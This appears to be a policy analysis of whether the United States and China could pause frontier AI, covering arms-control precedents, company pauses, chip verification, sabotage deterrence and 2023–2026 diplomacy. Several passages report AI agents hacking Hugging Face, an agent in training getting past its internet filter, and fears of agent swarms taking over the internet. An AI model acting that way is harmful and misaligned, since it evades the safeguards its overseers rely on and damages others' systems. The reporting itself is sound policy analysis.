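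The exchange had slowed by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it, blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching election. He also thought Washington had not expected the Soviet Union to make its own offers, which Washington then had to match to preserve the goodwill. A president who made a first offer on AI could face the same problem. If Beijing responded by proposing, say, that both sides drop their technology export controls, Washington would have to give up something it wants to keep or look insincere.

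### Weapons given up without inspections

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the disposal of the American stockpile and limited further work to defence. He did not make this conditional on anything the Soviet Union did. In 1971 Moscow, which had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, without an inspection system.

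The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. At its peak it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed.

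Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons still looks right. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and little military use for biological ones, so stopping did not make it less safe, even though the Soviet Union cheated for about two decades. A government that stopped developing AI could not count on remaining as safe. If its rival was secretly building a superintelligence, it would need to find out in far less than two decades.

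The largest exchange of unilateral steps began on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

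The two sides together withdrew about 17,000 tactical warheads from service, by a common estimate. Outsiders have never been able to confirm Russia's share because the pledges came with no inspections and no agreed count of each side's starting stockpile. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, and they believe it still has 1,000 to 2,000 such weapons.

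Bush could accept this uncertainty because he had little use left for the American weapons. Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so artillery shells based in West Germany no longer had an obvious target. He also feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its own warheads as it broke up. Not everyone agrees that the United States gave up little by withdrawing its weapons. NIPP (2025), an American defence think tank, listed an article on the withdrawals under the heading "The Pernicious Effects of Arms Control on Extended Deterrence". Extended deterrence is the nuclear protection that the United States offers its allies.

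These governments mostly stopped activities that they had just finished or no longer much needed, which is not true of frontier AI. A pause that the other side doesn't match could also do harm beyond the lost lead. In Gan's scenario, a monthly limit on risk in the leading country lowers the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, but raises the risk for the world if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader mostly in the last stretch, when the follower can catch up while both have very capable systems.

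### What AI companies have done

Companies have also tried restraint, and Anthropic's policy change in 2026 showed how much it depends on competitors. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Osgood's terms, the company had decided that it could not sustain a unilateral step that nobody reciprocated.

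The pauses later that year were mostly responses to accidents. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an agent in training at OpenAI got past its internet filter. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it did not ask a competitor or China to stop as well.

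One exchange between the companies did follow Osgood's pattern. In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it and check its safety practices. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. The step was visible, required relatively little sacrifice and was easy to reverse, whereas slowing down has none of these advantages. Anthropic made no similar commitment to slow its own development, so OpenAI had none to match. However, Barrett reported that the heads of both companies told the UN Security Council they were willing to slow down.

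*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a fuller scheme for companies. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify the other developers, who would pause related work until everyone had adequate safeguards. One obstacle is antitrust law, which in many countries restricts agreements among competitors to hold back a product.

Even if every leading American developer paused, Beijing could not treat this as a promise from the United States. The companies could restart whenever they liked, and a new competitor could hire their staff and rent their chips. The American government could also start a project of its own. In the same month that Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, President Trump told the head of Nvidia that the United States must beat China and that fears about AI were a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace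 debate grows*.

Kennedy, Nixon and Bush commanded the armed forces that held the weapons, but private companies own the frontier models. A president who changed his mind and wanted to offer Beijing a pause would therefore need either the companies' cooperation or enough legal power to stop them, which existing law probably does not give him. Xi would probably find a pause easier to arrange, since Chinese regulators can stop a company's plans within days when the leadership wants them to.

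### Whether either government has made an offer

Neither government appears to have publicly offered to stop frontier development if the other does. The closest thing to an offer is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The United States would also pursue international agreements and use policies such as export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office.

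Casar's argument for going first is close to Osgood's. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he says that American guardrails would "show China that we're serious about getting to a deal". He adds that a pause would slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. Gan's model gives this some support, since the follower in it gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and slows when the leader stops. But that figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of Chinese companies. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, called the hope that China would follow "extremely naive and extremely dangerous".

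As an offer to Beijing, the bill has some flaws. The pause would end when American officials finished their rules, so China could not extend it by pausing too. If China kept racing, only another act of Congress could lift the permanent ban. And Beijing would probably see export controls used to stop superintelligence abroad as much like the existing ones. Congress could fix the first flaw by letting the president extend the pause by six months each time China matched it. These flaws may not matter soon, since the Los Angeles Times thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Guthrie doubted that even a bipartisan AI safety bill would come before 2027.

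So far, Chinese officials have had only the American companies' proposals to respond to. Asked about the calls to slow down, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Mint. An analyst in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Qi interviewed Chinese experts for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). They saw little difference between the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't, because they thought both groups wanted to contain China.

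Amodei's essay gave them grounds for this. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Osgood had warned that rivals soon notice when an initiative is insincere. A proposal to slow down together is hard to believe when it comes with a plan to hold the other side back. The American government has sent similar signals. Global Times reported that it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

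Beijing has not refused a real offer, but it has shown little interest in going first. Mint reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not advocated slowing down for safety, although the country's internet regulator has issued a framework that stresses the need to watch for AI moving beyond human control. The steps the two governments have negotiated are useful but do not limit either side's development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects them to share methods for testing models and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

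### Whether the other side could see a pause

The pauses in nuclear testing worked as signals because each side could see for itself whether the other was testing. An AI pause is much harder to observe from abroad, and research on better algorithms needs no special building. If China suspected that an American pause was fake, the United States would give up progress and get no credit for it.

Supporters reply that a country could make its pause visible. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. One government could begin some of this alone by publishing a register of its large data centres, announcing every large training run in advance and letting outside evaluators check that its developers had started no unannounced ones.

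The register would have to be very accurate. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 120,000 H100s for a hundred days at half their peak speed. The United States has very roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, so a developer could hide such a run on 1 percent of them. China has about 2 million, so a developer there would need 6 percent. Counting chips would therefore give Beijing less assurance of an American pause than it would give Washington of a Chinese one. American companies find it hard to keep secrets, however, because their employees talk to reporters and move to competitors, and customers would notice a long gap between new models. Washington could learn much less about Chinese developers in these ways.

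Embedded evaluators would help only partly, because they could confirm that a company had stopped a particular run but not that another company or a government laboratory had stopped too. Beijing would also have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, so at least some would have to come from countries that both sides accept. It would be technically harder to prove to another country that an AI system has the properties its owner claims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not threaten their existence, finds several unsolved problems in providing such proof.

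The most promising first steps therefore reveal information without restricting development. The United States could publish its register, or notify China before each large training run, and invite China to do the same. It would lose little by either step if China ignored it. If China reciprocated, the United States could announce that no American company would start a run above 10²⁷ FLOP for six months, and offer to renew the limit if China adopted it and opened its largest data centres to inspectors.

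Washington would learn more from China's answer on inspections than from its answer on the limit. China has about a sixth of America's computing capacity and could probably carry out fewer runs of that size anyway, so it would give up little by accepting the limit. Opening its data centres would be a real concession, because the government guards them closely. If Beijing refused, Washington could lift the limit after six months. Whether that delay would be tolerable depends on how far ahead the United States was when it made the offer.

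## The case for keeping the lead and negotiating later, or not at all

A country far ahead of its rival can slow down for a while without being overtaken. Some Americans therefore want the United States to widen its lead over China before it proposes any limits to Beijing. Others would discourage a race by threatening sabotage, which needs no treaty. Some oppose any binding limits on AI.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

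Anthropic's chief executive has made the best-known case for bargaining from strength. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.

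Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. None of these steps requires halting training. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

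Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China, but he considers a Chinese lead a grave danger. Besides the ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, he wants Washington to act against smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his prediction that such measures would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years, when he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically.

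Amodei's company, Anthropic, has long argued that chips are the right place to apply pressure. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) called access to AI chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in compute but Chinese models are not far behind.

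Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that extending the lead would buy time to manage risks and would strengthen the United States in international negotiations. The second claim makes sense if China would rather stop the race than lose it. A lead would also make an agreement safer to sign because, as in Gan's model, a follower that cheated would take longer to catch up.

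But a lead also limits how long a country can slow down alone. If China is seven months behind and keeps to its own pace, American developers can spend at most seven extra months on safety before China catches up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies copy efficiency gains that American labs have proven, and benefit from leaks and espionage. The estimate supports Representative Casar's argument that an American pause would slow China too.

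By that estimate, the United States could delay for a little over a year at most and still be first. The real limit is probably lower, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already released. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI. That may be right for a delay of some months, but the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, longer than any plausible lead.

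The plan also assumes that a careful developer can build very powerful AI safely. Amodei believes this and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, it matters much less which country builds it first.

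### The Chinese objection to chip controls

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms and technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei's proposal was contradictory because he wants China's help in slowing AI while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suspected that Amodei had a commercial motive, because cheap Chinese open-source models are taking business from Anthropic. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes more valuable when people think its technology will decide the fate of nations.

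China Daily made the argument about trust most directly, saying that a zero-sum contest makes cooperation on AI's risks harder. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes the newspaper describing the American companies' plan as a club that drafted its "membership rules" before announcing the guest list.

These critics were speaking in state-run media, where nobody was likely to defend American export controls. Their points about motive don't show that the controls are unwise, since Anthropic could profit from a correct policy. Xiang's complaint is more serious. Rivals can negotiate while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades, but each has to gain something by signing. If Washington kept every chip control after China accepted limits on training, China would have agreed to remain behind.

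Export controls give Washington leverage only if it might relax them. Amodei's November essay doesn't solve this problem, since he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to encourage a deal that slows both countries. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects a middle path. That might leave Washington with controls too loose to secure a long lead and too rigid to bargain with.

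China can also apply pressure. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that tougher American measures could lead Beijing to restrict exports of the rare earths used in missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution adds that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a way to restrain both countries without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the training-data company Scale AI. They fear that a state with superintelligence could dominate all others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A rival would find both outcomes intolerable, so it would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each government would expect this and hold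 back from a bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage could escalate in stages. A government would begin by spying on the rival's project, then covertly corrupt its training runs or damage its equipment through cyberattacks. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that data centres are easy enough to disable that this standoff already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what they would do at each stage, build large data centres away from cities and eventually let rivals see more of what happens inside. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

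They reject a crash American programme to reach superintelligence first, because China would notice and respond. This sets them apart from those who want the largest possible lead. The position is surprising for Wang, who less than two months earlier had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

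They are equally sceptical of a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger a moratorium, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues includes inspections and, as a last resort, attacks on facilities. The two proposals therefore differ less over the use of force than over whether governments should agree on what is forbidden before making threats.

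### Replies to the deterrence proposal

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, was among the first replies. It argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading and that MAIM could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence threatens a state for launching an attack, while MAIM threatens it for developing a technology, which gives a nervous government a reason to strike first.

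The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubted that governments could tell when to act. They could miss a real project or attack a harmless one. Spies can count chips and watch data centres, but they may not detect an algorithmic breakthrough, and the last stage of progress might be too fast for anyone to respond.

It is also unclear when sabotage should begin. Hendrycks and his co-authors focus on the point when AI systems do AI research with little human involvement. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis of MIRI argued that this threshold is too vague and may come too late, and that governments need clearer limits that apply earlier. Events in 2026 support him. Amodei said publicly that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, and China's commerce ministry replied that the United States was pursuing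 "technological hegemony", as Stan reported. Yet no one publicly threatened to disable a data centre. Supporters could say that full automation was still some way off, but that shows how hard the line is to define.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics by arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact red lines, and that AI companies are much easier to spy on than a secret weapons programme. This is a fair reply for slow, conspicuous projects, because a government can be deterred without being certain that it would be attacked.

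The more a government values dominance, the more likely sabotage must be to succeed in order to deter it. If it values dominance at nine times what it would lose if a rival wrecked its project, trying is worthwhile on average unless the sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of succeeding in time. Cyberattacks are rarely that reliable. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have used against Iran's nuclear programme, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. The threat of bombing would deter more, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either might doubt that the other would carry it out.

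Deterrence might discourage an open rush to build superintelligence but do little about gradual progress by many companies. The parts of the deterrence proposal that would make it safer, such as agreed red lines and inspections, would also make up much of a treaty.

### The case against any binding limits

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known statement of the fear of losing to China when he wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance" and the West does not. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge.

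This objection is powerful against an American pause that China ignores, but weaker against a treaty that stops both countries, where it depends on whether China could cheat undetected. Transformer also notes that American technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg did so before the Senate. As with Anthropic's support for chip controls, that is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to dismiss it.

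The United States and China also may not be competing for the same thing. *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI has no single threshold that gives a country a decisive or permanent advantage, and that Chinese companies compete mostly on price and wide adoption. If so, the United States would lose less by slowing down than Andreessen fears, but the case for a treaty would also be weaker, because the treaty is based on the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive.

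Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a fuller argument along these lines in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when technology improves quickly. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can build AI, since restrictions concentrate power in a few hands and make everyone depend on those few getting it right. They wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents can do damage well before society has adapted to them. However, better defences against hacking, which they would favour, might also have stopped the attack.

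A halt would also delay the good that advanced AI might do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million preventable deaths. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A twenty-year delay would have to reduce it by about 7.5 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1 percent should therefore support a short pause, if it works, and oppose a long one. The loss would be smaller if work on medical AI continued during the halt, as most of the drafts allow.

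Opponents of a treaty can still support regulating AI developers. One alternative is to make companies liable for the harm their products cause. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed this option in connection with a reply to Amodei from David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. Liability is a sensible way to deal with ordinary damage, but it would do little about a disaster that was too large for any company to pay for or that destroyed the courts.

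### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

The United States had a clearer lead in 1946 than it has now, because no other country had an atomic bomb. On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

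Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and countries would work out international controls afterwards.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviets also expected Western countries to hold a majority on the new authority. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed in exchange for a promise from a country it could not inspect. The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the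 Security Council.

The two sides disagreed about more than the order of concessions. In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring the ban and the controls into force at the same time, but it still rejected international ownership and the kind of inspections Washington wanted. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he may never have intended to give it up. The talks had broken down by the summer of 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

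The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years without producing an agreement. It gave the Soviet Union an urgent reason to catch up, while the United States enlarged its stockpile from about nine bombs to well over a hundred. Those who want to negotiate from strength need to explain why a smaller lead in AI would work better. They might reply that the Soviet Union could mine its own uranium and build its own reactors, whereas China still cannot make the best chips. That difference is real, but it would disappear if China learned to make them.

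A dispute over AI could easily take the same form, with the United States keeping its chip controls until inspectors were at work in China and China wanting the controls lifted first. Small exchanges would put less at risk. For example, the United States could let Chinese companies rent computing capacity in monitored data centres in return for inspections of a few Chinese sites. If the inspections stopped, it could cut off the rented capacity in a day, whereas it could not recall chips it had sold.

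### Whether a lead helps or hinders agreement

Treaty advocates worry that the leading country will never think the time is right to negotiate. While it is far ahead, it expects to win and sees little reason to stop, and if its lead shrinks, it wants to rebuild that lead before talking. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports Trump's comment that "whoever wins AI wins", a view that leaves little room for an agreement at any stage.

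But a lead would not make every government less willing to stop. A government that thought nobody could control superintelligence would want to stop however far ahead it was, and its lead would give it time to catch a country that broke the treaty. So the effect of a lead depends largely on what the leading government believes about the technology. Widening the lead does not change those beliefs, and success may well strengthen the people who want to win.

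The follower's reaction matters too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough power to defend themselves, but he asks how China would respond if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, China would respond with sabotage. A moderate lead might therefore be more useful in negotiations than a lead "as large as possible", which Amodei wants.

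Some people expect a deal only after a disaster. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to approve it. He expects an AI accident that kills many people to bring Trump and Xi together directly. He also says nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. An emergency deal would therefore need as much advance preparation as a treaty kept ready for a crisis. The accident might also be impossible to contain.

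Amodei's timeline makes waiting look risky. He expects the American lead to widen over three to five years, but fears very destructive agents within one year. The Baruch Plan talks took three years and produced no agreement, and the START talks took nine. If the United States waited until its lead was secure to negotiate, AI systems might be doing most AI research before the two sides had agreed on how to count chips.

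Supporters of a longer lead can reduce this risk without giving up their strategy. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. This work would shorten the lead only slightly, and the two governments would need it whether they negotiated now, in five years or after an accident.

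## What the US and Chinese governments have said and agreed, 2023–2026

The United States and China began an official AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, but neither has accepted a binding limit on AI development. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, but the convention would not limit frontier training. In their agreements with each other on AI, US and Chinese leaders have stated principles and promised to talk, but no treaty or inspection enforces these political commitments.

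| Date | Commitment | Record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Countries should cooperate on the risks of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration, with 26 other countries and the EU |
| March and July 2024 | AI should be safe, and poorer countries should get help in using it | Two UN General Assembly resolutions |
| November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of the leaders' meeting in Lima |
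| September 2026 | The two governments will hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' accounts of the Washington summit |
| November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | A television interview with the US treasury secretary |
| November 2026 | The two countries will create "joint guardrails" | A press conference by Trump |

The public evidence for the last two commitments is mainly what American officials said after the leaders met. China's account of the meeting is more general.

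### Common principles, 2023–2024

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but set no limits and created no institution. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China agreed to cooperate on testing new models.

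Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic and defended chip controls before the Senate, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

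The US and China cooperated more easily at the UN. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each government supported the other's resolution. But these resolutions are only recommendations, and neither covers military AI. The Chinese resolution also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, an indirect criticism of American export controls.

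Biden and Xi agreed on the most specific rule in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning to let AI make that decision, and the United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022. The statement included no way to check compliance, and one would be very hard to design because the software is inside each country's most secret systems. The statement is still a useful precedent because it shows that the two governments can agree on a decision that AI must not make. A limit on AI training would be a much larger step, because it would stop something that companies in both countries are doing now.

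### Opposing plans in 2025

The Trump administration soon moved away from joint statements. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The declaration would not have restricted any American company, so the administration refused mostly on principle.

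On 23 July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. It called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies, tighter enforcement of chip controls and resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies. It also recommended that government experts evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Treaty inspectors would need similar skills, but the plan proposed no international limit for them to enforce.

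China published its own plan three days later. Premier Li Qiang presented it at an AI conference in Shanghai and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based there. The plan gives the UN a central role and supports common safety standards, but also promotes faster adoption of AI and wider access for developing countries. It does not propose a ceiling on training. Xi repeated the proposal for the organisation at a summit in South Korea that November.

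The disagreement became explicit at the UN in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. But the day before, Trump had offered to lead an international effort to use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons. His administration was therefore willing to consider international verification in a field where it would lead and the rules would not slow American AI companies.

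China repeatedly called for global AI rules, which made it seem much closer than the United States to supporting a treaty, but the rules it proposed would spread the technology as well as govern it. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it would clearly benefit from an organisation that widens access and opposes export controls. By July 2026, it had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Neither its proposals nor these partnerships commit China to stop training frontier models.

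### From the Beijing summit to the first talks

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef plants and poultry imports but does not mention AI. A few days later, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs using the technology.

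That shared worry makes talks easier, since neither government has to accuse the other or give anything up. It also suggests a narrower agreement than the treaty drafts propose. The two governments could cooperate closely to keep powerful models away from criminals while each built more powerful ones.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time of the summit that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI constructively because the United States was ahead. This is the argument for negotiating from strength, and the start of talks is some evidence for it. But China had held talks in Geneva two years earlier, and it had its own reasons to want recognition as the other leading AI power.

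Academic commentators, who were not speaking for either government, disagreed about what the summit had achieved. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising and said the summit had put AI in a more practical framework for dialogue. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, at Stanford University, were more cautious about the new channels for consultation.

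In July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. They would be the first official US–Chinese dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation.

The choice of Bessent meant that the official in charge of trade negotiations with China would also handle AI. The US had sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department to Geneva. A treasury secretary has more authority to make a deal than they had, and he can offer economic concessions in return for safety measures. But a dispute about soybeans or rare earths could then hold up the talks on AI.

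*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that US and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations shortly before the summit, and describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 24 September 2026) calls this the first AI dialogue and notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time.

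### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese government listed eight results from the visit, with AI seventh. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

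The American text is almost the same. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November". The two governments probably negotiated the shared wording, so the dialogue and the incident channel are more firmly established than anything the leaders have agreed about AI since.

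The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The ministry politely avoided adopting the term, and the Chinese list of results kept "AI".

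The US government now applies the term "superintelligence" to all AI, so the dialogue's name is not evidence that the two governments are discussing AI that would surpass humans at everything, or that they are making progress towards a treaty on it.

The incident channel is the most practical result. If an AI system built in one country attacked computers in the other, a quick message might keep the second government from treating it as a deliberate attack. But the short paragraphs announcing the channel do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or require companies to tell their government first, so its usefulness depends on what officials know and choose to share.

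Even simple arrangements can move slowly. A related military memorandum, on crisis communication and prevention, concerns accidents between armed forces, which the two countries have been discussing for decades. The September results included a promise to conclude it "as soon as possible", and defence officials discussed the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the memorandum was still unfinished that month and that differing views within the US administration had slowed the work.

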